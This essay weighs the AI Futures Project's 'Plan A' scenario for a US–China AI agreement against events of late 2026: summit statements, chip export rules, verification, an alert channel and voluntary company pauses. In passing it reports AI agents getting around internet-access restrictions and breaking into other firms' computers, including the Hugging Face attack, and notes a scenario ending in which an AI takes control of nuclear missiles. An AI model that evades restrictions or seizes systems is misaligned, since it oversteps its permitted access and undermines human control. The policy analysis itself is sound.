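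The exercise can show how a plan might fail, but not how often it would succeed. Plan A states that its story follows a case in which governments carry out the plan successfully, though imperfectly and only just in time. Estimating the odds would require many stories, including some in which governments carry out the plan badly. The project's war games are closer to this, though only about ten began with both countries interested in such a deal.

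Friedman objects that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy requires. A writer can reasonably assume that a plan is adopted and ask what happens next. But the government that adopts Plan A also has to run it for a decade, so a writer who starts with an unusually wise government may underestimate the mistakes a normal one would make.

Friedman gives reasons to expect such mistakes. Private companies own the American laboratories and data centres, Congress controls laws and spending, courts hear property claims, and the states influence energy and construction. Even a president who won an election on AI would be constrained by all of them. He also argues that China can direct companies and build power stations quickly, but is poorly suited to independent audits or honest disclosure about military projects. The United States has better legal institutions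 but much less ability to reorganise an industry quickly. Plan A needs each country to have the strengths of both. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would also demand something for their cooperation, since they make the chips or the machines used to produce them.

A consultant whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise the scenario made a different objection. He called it an optimistic forecast, somewhere between a prediction and a recommendation, so readers can't easily tell which events the authors want, which they merely accept, and which they dislike but include for realism. In the story, people hand over control to AI systems only a year after they begin to trust them. The consultant would want a far slower handover, because ordinary people could not understand and consent to it so quickly. Readers can't tell from the story alone whether the authors disagree with him,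 or agree but think that nothing slower is politically possible.

This matters for the odds because beliefs about what is possible can be self-fulfilling. If even people who fear AI publish a plan with five centuries of progress in five years, politicians may conclude that nobody serious wants anything slower. The consultant advised removing every date after the agreement, so that the pace would depend on the research and voters' choices. Another reader replied that the supplements discuss which policies are plausible or desirable and explain the handover at length. That answers the complaint for people who read the supplements, but most people will hear only the title. A short label on each major event, such as "recommended" or "expected", would help them more.

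The consultant also thought the scenario underestimated domestic politics. He expects AI to cause serious disruption inside both countries well before superintelligence. He argues that Republicans fear censorship by AI companies, Democrats fear the power of technology billionaires, and the Chinese Communist Party fears anything that helps its citizens organise. If he is right, both governments may want to slow down for their own reasons, and a treaty would require less of them than Friedman supposes. But the same fear might equally lead a government to seize the technology. The Party, for example, could use AI for surveillance and censorship.

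### The conditions at the end of 2026

A cooperative path needs at least five conditions, and American and Chinese conduct in 2026 gives some evidence on each. A condition that the governments have already met does not lower the overall probability. If they had certainly met two of the five, and each of the other three had a 70 per cent chance, multiplying those chances would give a 34 per cent chance of meeting all five.

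| Condition | What would count as meeting it | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared recognition of danger | Both governments treat loss of control as a serious and urgent possibility | Partly met |
| Domestic limits | Each country's law limits how capable its companies' AI may become, or how fast | Absent |
| Verification capacity | Each side can check the other's declared chips and search for hidden ones | Partly met |
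| A US–China channel | Officials meet regularly and can warn each other of accidents | Partly met |
| Binding terms | Written obligations, with consequences for breaking them | Absent |

### Alarm without limits

President Trump's language has changed more than his policy. At a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is his preferred name for AI in general.) A day later he told reporters that the technology "may be too super" and that he and Xi Jinping would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that this was new for Trump, who had insisted that regulation would help China to win.

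Events at home seem to have contributed. Growing technology outages had led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director, and voters of both parties had shown in the midterm elections that they opposed unlimited data centre construction. Plan A's story also begins with a series of alarming events that changes minds in Washington. But a government worried about outages may only buy better security. Trump still calls AI "almost completely good", whereas Plan A is motivated by fear of extinction or dictatorship.

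On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he could hardly imagine humanity controlling a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than people in every field. He also rejected a "handover" of society to AI. Plan A raises the same concern about control but differs from Wang on how the transition should end, so a coalition for slowing down could split over what the extra time is for.

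In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to match it, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry did not need to slow down.

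OpenAI has also stopped work on its own initiative. It paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and in September it announced a wider pause after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. These decisions show that a leading company can stop, at least briefly, without a treaty. But a company that is two months ahead of its rivals and pauses alone for two weeks gives up about a quarter of its lead.

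No American law requires any company to do the same. The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September covers internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, responded to Wang's essay by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, saying this could not wait until 2027. Her proposal faces an obstacle in Trump, who has promised not to let anyone "control or stifle" the technology.

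The federal government has acted much more firmly against China's access to chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. The rule limits how much computing power a rival can use, but not what American companies build with theirs.

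### Better records, harder targets

Verification is further along in theory than in practice. According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project itself acknowledges that many essential systems don't exist yet, and that core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring is behind schedule or hasn't started. Under Plan A, verification would have to go from early prototypes to declarations covering about 99 per cent of the world's AI computing power in roughly three years. The condition is partly met because governments can already use satellites and sales records, but they could not verify compliance with a treaty today.

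American chip policy may make the job easier and harder. Enforcing the new rule will presumably require cloud companies to find out who their customers really are, and inspectors could later use those records. But Trump says he wants to sell China only older chips and would accept selling it none. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary who leads the talks with China, says Chinese companies are ordering few of Nvidia's H200s because they are trying to develop their own chips (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). As the share of Chinese-made chips grows, the United States will depend more on being allowed into Chinese factories.

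Trump has also threatened penalties against companies that build data centres outside the United States. Such penalties would keep American chips where American officials can easily find them. But they are incompatible with Plan A's proposal to put new American data centres within China's reach in countries such as Mongolia, and with its offer of data centres to other countries that join. A later president could reverse the policy, but data centres built in the meantime would still be in the United States.

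### A channel with no published rules

The two governments have made the most progress on dialogue. They held their first talks on AI in September, as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Chinese vice premier He Lifeng chaired the talks. Later that month, when Xi visited Washington, the two countries announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

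*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". In both, the purpose of the dialogue is to exchange views on risks and benefits, which obliges neither side to do anything.

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in November that the next talks would cover the alert channel and sharing methods for testing AI. Shared tests would be a useful start, because two governments that measure dangerous abilities differently could not agree on a ceiling for them. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* says the two sides confirmed 27 November as the date, but it is unclear whether the meeting took place as planned.

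EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements don't say who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after a warning. Suppose an American company finds that its agents have broken into another firm's computers, as happened in July. An official then has to decide whether to tell Beijing before anyone knows how far the agents have spread. A warning might help China protect its networks, but it would also reveal what American AI can do and how badly its developer controlled it. Without a rule agreed beforehand, officials will be tempted to wait. If they warn about every minor incident, the other side may stop paying attention.

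Placing the dialogue inside trade talks means that officials who already meet regularly can continue it through a quarrel, and that each side has concessions to offer. But AI safety might be traded away for concessions on soybeans or tariffs, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said in Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) that China was willing to use the bilateral channel, but that the United Nations should be the main one. Trump's opposition to "globalist" regulation makes a leading UN role unlikely for now, but Plan A doesn't need one at the start.

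The relationship also depends heavily on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A commenter on Plan A thought that only a right-wing president with firm support from his own side could make such a deal, as Richard Nixon did when he opened relations with China. Trump fits that description better than most politicians. But his term ends in January 2029, the year the scenario's agreement begins, so he would have to move well ahead of Plan A's timetable or leave the deal to a successor.

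### Guardrails still to be written

The "joint guardrails" have no published content, timetable or means of enforcement. The most specific result of the Shenzhen meeting is a spoken understanding that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Bessent described it in a television interview, but VOA notes that it appears in no written statement from the talks.

Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that they must still decide which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. An officer who approves a computer's target list in two seconds is only nominally involved in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warns that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.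 Even a clear rule would be hard to check, because inspectors at a data centre could not see who made a decision on a battlefield.

The understanding is still worth having, because it requires little of either side and gives officials a reason to discuss definitions. It might also complicate Plan A's ending, in which an AI system takes control of the nuclear missiles.

In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri suggests that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each country could write such duties into its own law and compare them with the other's, without admitting foreign inspectors. This would be a realistic first step towards binding terms, and it would give the United States some of the domestic limits it lacks. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested at the time. Duties that applied only at release would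 not have stopped them, so the rules would also have to cover what companies do with their systems before release.
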